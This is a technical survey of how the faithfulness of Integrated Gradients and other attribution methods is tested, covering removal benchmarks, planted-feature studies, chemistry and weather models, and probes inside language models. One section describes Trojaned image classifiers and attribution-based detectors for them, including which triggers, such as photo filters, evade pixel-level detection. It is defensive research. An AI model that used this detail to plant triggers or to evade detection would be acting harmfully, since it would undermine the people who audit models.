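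They treat the quick fall as an error of the test without retraining, but the original model almost certainly did use the 12 features. Those features contain the disturbance without the signal, so a least-squares model can use them to subtract the disturbance from the other four, just as the fever model used the warmth of the room. Setting them to zero brings the disturbance back. A retrained model can remove most of it by instead comparing the four informative features with one another. The quick fall therefore reflected the original model's use of the 12 features, while the level line showed what a new model could do without them.

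Attributions that are wrong about the model can also get a better ROAR score than faithful ones. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example that amounts to two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. Suppose a badly trained model uses only the second coin. Faithful attributions rank that coin highest, but after it is removed, a new model can still predict the label perfectly from the first. A method that always ranked the first coin highest, without examining any model, would get a better score.

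ROAR is therefore a reasonable test of whether the top-ranked pixels carry information about the label. It gives weak evidence about how a particular network would respond to masking those pixels, which is what matters for the causal neighbourhood.

### Gaps with a shape

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. Painting every stroke of a handwritten 7 grey removes the original pixel values but leaves a readable 7. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results of removal tests. It might explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal, since randomly removed pixels form no shape for a network to learn.

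Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), is meant to hide the gaps. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that ROAD fills in removed pixels by noisy linear interpolation, estimating them from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise. ROAD then tests the original network without retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation and also returns to the original question. It works only for images, because neighbouring entries in a medical record or a loan application don't resemble one another the way neighbouring pixels do.

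*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied ROAD to satellite images of burn scars, and Integrated Gradients came fourth out of nine methods. When the top-ranked features were removed first, it scored 0.132, compared with 0.114 for the best method and 0.234 for the worst. The methods in second to fifth place were too close to separate. The paper describes ROAD as reducing only some of the distortions caused by removing features.

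Interpolation would probably also make the causal neighbourhood less strange, as inpainting did for Zuo and Zeng. But the replacement pixels would then differ from the black baseline used to compute the attributions. A user would have to recompute the attributions with the filled-in image as the baseline, or accept that the ranking is based on a different change from the one the masking makes.

### A bias towards blurry maps

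ROAR and ROAD both tend to give better scores to attribution maps whose high values form solid patches. Song and colleagues showed this by removing pixels without using the network to choose them. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 71.0% for the scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

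A network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing bird's head from the surrounding leaves.

Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of several methods, including Integrated Gradients. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Even so, it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Another simple filter, which replaces each value with the highest value nearby, did almost as well. Without blurring, the amount of scatter in the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

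Zhang and colleagues had already seen this in 2021. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than their own method, but the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own maps. They still took the results as evidence against Integrated Gradients, whose maps are usually grainy.

The bias makes it hard to compare Integrated Gradients with smoother methods, but it doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients does worse than random pixels, which are about as scattered as possible. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting how scattered the maps are alongside the scores.

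### Changing the words of a question

Another way to test attributions is to edit text, since an edited question can still be a question. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to question-answering networks, using an empty question as the baseline.

They then checked the attributions by changing the questions. The scores predicted which changes would make a network's answer wrong and which would leave it unchanged.

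This result would be hard to explain if the attributions were unrelated to the networks' behaviour. Strange inputs are also less of a worry here than with photographs that have parts removed. But the result shows only that the attributions were a useful guide to a network's weak points. They could still be a poor guide to the effect of an arbitrary change.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, ran deletion tests on four language models. They replaced the sentences of a prompt, in order of attribution, with a token that marks the end of a text, and measured how quickly the original answer became less probable. The same token served as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They compared it with direct removal, which ranks each sentence by the effect of replacing that sentence alone. Lower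 scores are better:

| Task | Model | Integrated Gradients | Direct removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama 3 3B | 0.257 | 0.289 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 | 0.238 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.195 |
| Multi-step questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.474 | 0.341 |
| Multi-step questions | Qwen 3 8B | 0.395 | 0.305 |
| Repeating facts | Llama 3 8B | 0.299 | 0.245 |
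| Repeating facts | Qwen 3 8B | 0.210 | 0.207 |

Integrated Gradients did worse in seven of the eight cases, though sometimes only slightly. Direct removal has a built-in advantage, because it ranks sentences by almost exactly what the test measures. Walker and Ewetz also used only 20 steps to approximate the integral, which may be too few for a language model.

Both methods improved when the researchers took the models' intermediate reasoning into account. Suppose 30% of the influence on an answer comes directly from the first sentence of the prompt, and 70% from a sentence the model wrote while reasoning, which depends only on the prompt's second sentence. Counting only direct influence gives the prompt's second sentence no credit. Walker and Ewetz pass the credit back along the chain, so the prompt's two sentences get 0.3 and 0.7. To do this, they discard negative attributions and rescale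 the rest to add up to 1, so the results no longer satisfy completeness.

Integrated Gradients did better than direct removal on a different measure. The researchers added irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems and checked whether the attributions covered the relevant ones evenly. With Qwen 3 8B, Integrated Gradients scored 0.58 and direct removal scored 0.23, where 1 is best. The measure is based on which sentences a person would need to solve the problem, and a model might not use them all equally.

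### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Measures can disagree even when all of them concern the model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved in November 2026 that three common ones can put the same explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity is the average squared error when one uses the attributions to predict the effects of stated changes.
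- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top-ranked features remain.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top-ranked features are missing.

Low infidelity, a low sufficiency score and high comprehensiveness all count as faithful. The proof uses a model with four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 20. Masking each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Here are three possible sets of attributions, with the last two columns based on the two highest-ranked features:

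| Attributions | Error for single features | Drop when only the top two remain | Drop when the top two are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of attributions scores best on one of the three measures. The first perfectly predicts the effect of masking any single feature but scores worst on the other two measures, because features that matter little alone can matter a lot together. The model isn't especially contrived in one respect, since restoring a feature never lowers its output.

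Of the three measures, comprehensiveness is the closest to the causal neighbourhood, which masks the top-ranked features together. A detector that uses the causal neighbourhood therefore needs attributions that score well on comprehensiveness. Attributions that accurately predict the effect of removing single pixels may still score poorly on it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants with the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values of the first two features are 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments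 and the inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

Integrated Gradients would split the credit the same way if the joint effect were a product. But ranking by single changes isn't always better, because when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, it would leave out both.

### Agreement and validity

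Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combine the two main concerns of this debate in one definition, published in August 2026. It applies to a particular model and a stated family of interventions, and has two conditions:

- Agreement: the attributions predict the effects of the interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

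They argue that gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, fail the first condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes. This claim is too broad for Integrated Gradients, which can fail the condition only when features interact. They also argue that methods that remove features usually fail the second condition, for the reasons Hooker and colleagues gave.

The language model Steerling-8B is trained to fill in text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens randomly masked, so missing tokens are not unusual inputs for it. Each token's attribution is the change in a logit when that token alone is masked. Attributions therefore match the effect of removing a single token by definition. They may not match the effect of removing a group, because redundant words can each get an attribution of zero even if masking them all would change the logit.

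Validity seems a sensible condition for claims about what information a model uses, but it is too strict for claims about what a model does, because a model's response to a strange input is still its response. Adversarial images, for example, are often strange, but their effects on a network are real.

One could prepare an image classifier in the same way, by blackening random pixels during training, and then use that network for both the attributions and the masking, whereas ROAR tests a different network from the one it explains. This training would probably reduce the detector's false alarms on ordinary images, but the network might also keep adversarial labels more often after masking, so both rates would need measuring again. The attributions would probably change as well. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that Integrated Gradients concentrated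 its attributions on fewer pixels when networks were trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard measure of concentration rose from 0.61 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is an even spread and a value close to 1 means that a single pixel receives all the attribution.

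## Testing attributions where the true dependence is known

A low score on a removal test, with or without the retraining used in ROAR, can mean that the attributions are wrong or that the altered images confused the network. Researchers can resolve this ambiguity if they already know what the network depends on. One way to know is to plant a feature in the training data, as Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee did in the corner of their MNIST images.

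### Artefacts in bird photographs

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. A network trained on watermarked photographs of gulls may still rely on the gull itself. To address this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took pairs of similar bird species, gave every photograph one of two labels at random, and then altered only the photographs with the positive label. The alterations included a watermark, a blurred edge and a dimmed centre. Because the bird no longer predicts the label, a network that relies on the bird should be right about half the time. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were right more than 95% of the time and must have used the alteration.

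For these networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the region the alteration could affect. They expected nearly all of it to fall there. The region includes every place where a watermark might have appeared, because a network can also treat a missing watermark as evidence.

The five methods tested did not include plain Integrated Gradients. The best was GradientSHAP, an implementation of expected gradients. On average, it put 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The average pixel inside these regions therefore got about 3.3 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside them. Results varied a lot with the type of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

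Some of the remaining 31% may be faithful. High accuracy shows that the alteration decides the label, but the score can still vary with the bird. Suppose a network adds 10 to the score for a watermark and a tiny amount for each bright feather pixel. The watermark decides every label, but correct attributions would still give each bright feather pixel a tiny share, and these shares add up over tens of thousands of pixels. The test is therefore a better guide to whether a method finds the main cause than to how much of its map is wrong.

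### Clues that the user does not suspect

An engineer checking a medical network usually has no list of planted artefacts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They paired one label with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, for example by putting the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

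They confirmed by intervention which networks relied on the clue, adding it to images that each network had assigned to other labels and counting how many switched to the tied label. A network counted as "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and as "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every clue. They then compared the attribution maps of the two kinds of network, using Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods.

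The methods could reveal a visible clue such as the tag if the image contained it and the user asked about the label tied to it. They were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the clue, the maps from spurious and normal networks were too similar to show clearly that a network relied on it. Any method that explains a single input is likely to have this limitation, because an image without a tag has no tag pixels to highlight.

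The maps also gave false positives by highlighting clues in normal networks. This evidence is less clear, because adding a tag may change a network's score even if it rarely changes the label.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit to use. Participants who had not heard about the possible clues could not use any of the explanations to detect the problem. The study's attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, so the result doesn't directly concern Integrated Gradients. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown clues. The causal neighbourhood doesn't depend on people recognising a clue, because a program masks the top-ranked pixels whether or not anyone would have found them suspicious.

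### Molecules that follow a rule

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) invented 16 rules for whether a molecule binds to an imaginary protein. One rule was "contains a phenyl group", and others combined up to four such fragments with "and", "or" and "no". They labelled real molecules by each rule, so the fragments that determine each label are known exactly, and trained two kinds of network on the labels. For two fragments A and B, the data contained equal numbers of molecules with both, with neither, with only A and with only B.

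They used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero for every feature of an atom or a pair of atoms, and split each pair's attribution equally between its two atoms. If a rule requires a fragment, its atoms should have the highest attributions. If the rule forbids the fragment, they should have the lowest. McCloskey and colleagues summarized the ranking as an AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

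| Rule | Graph convolution network | Message passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The networks had an AUC of at least 0.99 on new molecules for all five rules. This could mean that the networks had learned the rules and that Integrated Gradients had failed on the last two.

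The researchers checked this by editing molecules. One molecule satisfied the last rule, and the network predicted a 97% probability that it would bind, but several ring atoms outside the rule had high attributions. The researchers changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 20%. In another case, changing one bond at a carbon with a misplaced attribution reduced the probability from 97% to 1.8%. They found at least one such edit for every rule with poor attributions.

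So the networks had passed the usual test by learning patterns that happened to accompany the right fragments in the database, rather than the rules themselves. The attributions helped to reveal this. A fuller test would also edit atoms with low attributions, because a fragile network might fail after almost any change.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already used Integrated Gradients to find a fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions although they had different neighbours, and the researchers then found that the network's design did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery* (2019) reports a success on an easier problem, in which a network had to recognise hydroxyl groups but reject carboxylic acids, which also contain a hydroxyl group. Integrated Gradients recovered the rule, using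 1,000 steps for each integral.

### Networks with weights set by hand

McCloskey and colleagues' experiment shows why knowing the rule behind the data is not enough to test attributions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give another example in *AttributionLab*, where a network was right on every training image but used only the objects near the edge and ignored equally informative ones in the centre. They therefore set the weights themselves instead of training a network.

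Zhang and colleagues' main network counts the pixels of several colours and returns the colour with the most. Each image has coloured patches on a dark grey background whose red, green and blue values are all 20. The relevant pixels are exactly those in the patches, because adding a patch pixel to the background or removing one changes the count. They scored each attribution method between 0 and 1 by combining precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, how fully the attribution covers those pixels. A method needed a score of 0.5 to pass.

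Integrated Gradients passed with the grey background as its baseline and failed with an all-black one. The two baselines look almost the same, but only the grey one has the same values as the background pixels, so it gives them no attribution.

I would not call the second result unfaithful without knowing what happens when background pixels turn black. In the answer key, a removed pixel turns grey. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to colours outside its design, to imitate a trained network's response to strange images. In that version, black pixels can change the output.

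The same version let them check the deletion and insertion tests against the pixels known to be relevant. They ranked the attribution methods by score on each test and by how well each method found those pixels. For the deletion test, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.47 when it reacted to them. For the insertion test, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.02 respectively.

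A second network takes images with a black background, counts the white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline found the white pixels almost perfectly in nearly every image, but its attributions can differ greatly in size from the effects of masking. With 100 white pixels the output is 10, so by symmetry and completeness each white pixel gets 0.1, but masking one lowers the output by 1. With 90 white pixels the output is 0, so every attribution is 0, but masking one white pixel raises the output to 29. The first error doesn't affect the score, because the scoring method rescales each attribution map before comparing it with the correct answer.

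*WOMBAT* (October 2026), a benchmark for molecular networks, tests Integrated Gradients on a network that detects a particular pattern of atoms. In one molecule, a carbon outside the pattern, next to a charged nitrogen, got a larger attribution than two atoms inside it, even though the network classifies the molecule correctly with or without that carbon. The carbon's attribution came from a spike in the gradient partway along the path, near the decision boundary. The error here comes from using the path to answer a question about removing an atom, whereas McCloskey and colleagues could trace misplaced attributions to their networks.

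### Moving the important pixels into another image

A Trojaned network has learned a hidden rule from training images that an attacker altered. The network works normally until an image contains the attacker's trigger, then gives the label that the attacker chose. In one example, a small yellow square makes the network label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An adversarial patch differs from a trigger because it can fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

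Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, used attributions to find triggers. Susmit Jha, who had worked on the causal neighbourhood, was one of them. Their detector has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for the network's label, and use a model of ordinary attribution maps to decide whether this one is unusual.
2. If it is, keep only the features whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the average.
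3. Insert these features into 100 clean images that have other labels.
4. Report a trigger if at least half of those images take the original image's label.

Step 2 keeps at most a fifth of the features, because no more than a fifth of any set of numbers can be that far above the set's average. Without such a limit the test would be trivial, since copying the entire image would always copy its label.

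Masking the yellow square tests whether it is necessary for the label "speed limit", and inserting it into other photographs tests whether it is sufficient. As with the dog's head and tail, masking can miss a trigger if the image contains another one, and inserting can miss one part of a trigger that works only when both parts are present.

Transplanting also reduces the problem of narrow leads, which made the 2019 masking results hard to interpret. A few ordinary pixels may reverse a narrow lead, but they would be unlikely to produce the same label in 50 unrelated images, most of which have wide leads. A successful transplant is therefore much stronger evidence that the chosen pixels cause the label. The test is less suitable for adversarial noise fitted to one photograph, because the noise may have no effect on other images even if it caused the original mistake.

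Kiourti and colleagues tried the detector on over 400 Trojaned networks. *MISA* defines attributions by the formula for Integrated Gradients, but the experiments used DeepSHAP, so the numbers are evidence for the transplant test more than for Integrated Gradients. These are the detection rates when the features were pixels and when they were values inside the network:

| Trigger | Pixels | Internal values |
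|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| False alarms on networks without a Trojan | 2.8% | 14.7% |

A photo filter changes every pixel, so it can't be isolated in a small set of pixels. Inside the network, a few values may represent the filter, and the method can change those instead. Filters are also a problem for the causal neighbourhood, which masks only pixels and relies on a few of them containing the cause.

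For triggers that stay the same from image to image, the detector caught an average of 97% of Trojaned images and falsely flagged an average of 15.5% of clean ones. If 1% of images carried a trigger, only about 6% of the flagged images would contain one. Some false alarms may still be correct about sufficiency, because the brightest part of a picture of a shirt may well be enough to make the classifier label other pictures as shirts, even without an attacker.

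The detection rate varied with the attribution method. On one network for traffic signs, the detector caught every Trojaned image when it used DeepSHAP, while a simplified version that chose the pixels with Grad-CAM, which produces much coarser maps, caught 70.7%. Transplanting random pixels would be a useful further control.

A year earlier, in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) had looked for Trojans without any image that contained a trigger. They computed attributions for labels that the network had not chosen, looked for neurons near the output that were consistently important for one of those labels, and increased these neurons' values step by step. Accuracy falls quickly in a Trojaned network, because the change switches on the hidden rule, and more gradually in a clean one. The attributions only identify candidate neurons,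 and increasing their values tests whether they can cause the behaviour. Across more than 1,000 networks, the method improved on earlier detectors by about 10%.

### A weather model with known equations

In a physical system the known equations can supply the right answer. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of convection and a standard example of chaos. Its three variables follow

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

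dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and occasionally crosses to the other. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. The network's predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variation in new data.

The equations determine how a small change in each variable now affects each variable later, so these true slopes can be computed without the network. Higgs and colleagues put the slopes into the formula for Integrated Gradients, with the average state as the baseline, and compared the result with the network's attributions. They built similar references for two other families of methods, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input.

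How accurate an attribution method appears depends heavily on which explanation is treated as the true one. Against the reference for their own family, methods got the sign right in 90% to 100% of cases, and the correlation between sizes was 0.86 to 0.99, excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Against the reference for the other attribution family, they got 65% to 76% of the signs right, and the correlation between sizes fell to between 0.19 and 0.33.

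The disagreements were largest on the lobes, where the network forecast best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors don't grow quickly there, so a network can forecast well with wrong slopes. In the unstable corridor between the lobes, the network's forecasts were worse but its slopes were closer to the true ones.

This comparison tests the network more than it tests Integrated Gradients. Both sets of attributions use the same formula, so with enough steps, any gap between them must come from differences between the network's slopes and the real ones. An accurate network can still get the attributions wrong because completeness only fixes their total. If the network's outputs are correct at both the baseline and the input, its attributions for each output must have the right sum, but they could be 1 and 3 where the true ones are 3 and 1. For a forecaster, Integrated Gradients is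 a useful way to find such differences, although the path also crosses states that the real system never visits.

### Hidden units and activation patching

The formula also works inside a network. If we treat everything after a chosen layer as a function of that layer's values, each of its hidden units gets an attribution just as a pixel does, and completeness holds for those units.

Activation patching measures a hidden unit's effect directly by replacing its value with the one it takes on another input, as Geiger and colleagues did with their adding network. The replacement comes from a real input, so it is less unusual than an arbitrary zero, but its combination with the other units' values may still be one the network has never produced.

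Patching every unit or connection separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a single gradient, so it fails when the output has levelled off. Averaging gradients between the unit's original and patched values, as Integrated Gradients does, avoids this failure.

In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov applied this idea to the connections between a language model's components by averaging gradients over a path between two prompts. They used the scores to select circuits, small sets of connections meant to account for one behaviour, and tested each circuit by disabling everything outside it. Circuits chosen with averaged gradients preserved the behaviour better than those chosen with a single gradient. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, also found that attribution methods and methods that learn which connections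 to keep were among the best at locating circuits. These tests evaluate a whole set of connections, so they do not show that each connection's score is accurate.

### Apollo Research's defence

The most careful argument for using Integrated Gradients between hidden layers is in *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. The post starts from four of the axioms from 2017 and adds a fifth, about rotation.

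A layer's values are the coordinates of a point, and the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. For example, if a layer has the values (3, 4) and the baseline is (0, 0), rotating the axes can turn the point into (5, 0). Apollo Research argues that the first coordinate should now get all the attribution, because the second is inactive. The straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 0) ensures this. Other paths may not. If a path raises the first original value to 3 and then the second to 4, the second rotated coordinate falls to −2.4 and returns to 0. If the output is the product of the two rotated coordinates, this path attributes −6 to the first and 6 to the second, although the output and the second coordinate are both zero at each end of the path.

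This is a good reason to prefer straight lines when the axes have no special meaning. It is less persuasive just after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the original axes matter. The post's claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method with all five properties also relies on Friedman's theorem, which has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found.

Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the baseline. A zero baseline is simple, but the average over the training data may be more typical. With average baselines, the attributions may not add up properly from one layer to the next, because the average output of a nonlinear function can differ from its output at the average input.

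One reader objected that the slope at the baseline shouldn't matter and that completeness isn't worth having. The first objection holds for small changes near the input, but not for a change that takes a unit all the way to its baseline. The reply to the second was that scores without some limit on their total are hardly attributions. Neither side seems to have a decisive argument about completeness, and someone who only wants to know the effect of an intervention doesn't need it.

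The practical argument for Integrated Gradients is that it takes less compute when there are many connections to test. For a few units it is slower, since removing one unit takes a single run. But suppose a researcher wants the effect on the final output of every connection between two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each. Removing the connections one at a time takes a million runs, while Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes about 50,000 runs forwards and backwards, by the estimate in the discussion.

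Apollo Research summarizes a connection over many inputs by squaring the attributions, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A plain average can be misleading because positive and negative attributions cancel.

### 116 features of a language model

That cancellation probably explains part of a poor result from October 2026. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to study how the language model GPT-2 Small represents the sentiment of film reviews. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal values as a much longer list of features. Most of these features are zero at any time, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts.

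They trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict sentiment from the features, one linear and one with a hidden layer. They kept 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. They used Integrated Gradients to divide each probe's output among the features. To measure the real effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful" changed.

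| Score | Size, linear probe | Direction, linear probe | Size, probe with hidden layer | Direction, probe with hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | not applicable |

The entries are rank correlations with the measured effects. Integrated Gradients gave some information about which features had large effects, but none of its correlations for direction differed clearly from zero. The attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the second probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn that agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

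But the result for direction is weak evidence against Integrated Gradients. The average attribution of feature j in the linear probe is

wⱼ × (average of feature j over the test sentences − its average over 100 training sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling error. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.28 in the test sentences. If its average in the 100 training sentences is 0.30, its attribution is −0.04. With another 100 sentences, it could be 0.26, and the attribution would be 0.04. The sign is then close to a coin toss, although the weight hasn't changed. The size is less arbitrary, because features with large weights and variable values tend to get larger errors in either direction.

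Attributions for individual sentences avoid this cancellation. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, give identical results for the linear probe. When the researchers set active features to zero one at a time, the correlation for direction was −0.31 with the averages and 0.14 with the sentence's own attributions, which is better but still low.

Another problem is that the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. A probe can use information that GPT-2 does not use, as Geiger and colleagues showed with a neuron whose output weight was zero. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could therefore predict GPT-2's behaviour badly.

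Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, the attributions for the individual sentence identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because the features are zero about 87% of the time. A feature that has just disappeared is therefore often close to its average and gets little attribution. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar difference between present and missing watermarks.

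### Why the tests disagree

Attributions predicted the effects of interventions far better in Dhawan's fruit fly network than in GPT-2. In the fruit fly study, the attributions and interventions concerned the same network and the same kind of change. In the GPT-2 study, both the network and the kind of change differed. The attributions measured a probe's departure from the average, while the interventions raised a feature in the language model above its current value.

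The causal neighbourhood meets both conditions by design, because it masks pixels with their baseline values and runs the same network that produced the attributions.

But the network that returns a remainder also meets them. Its attributions can still differ greatly from the effects of masking, because the effect of one pixel depends on how many others are white. For an image with 90 white pixels, no attributions would be positive, so Algorithm 1 would mask nothing.
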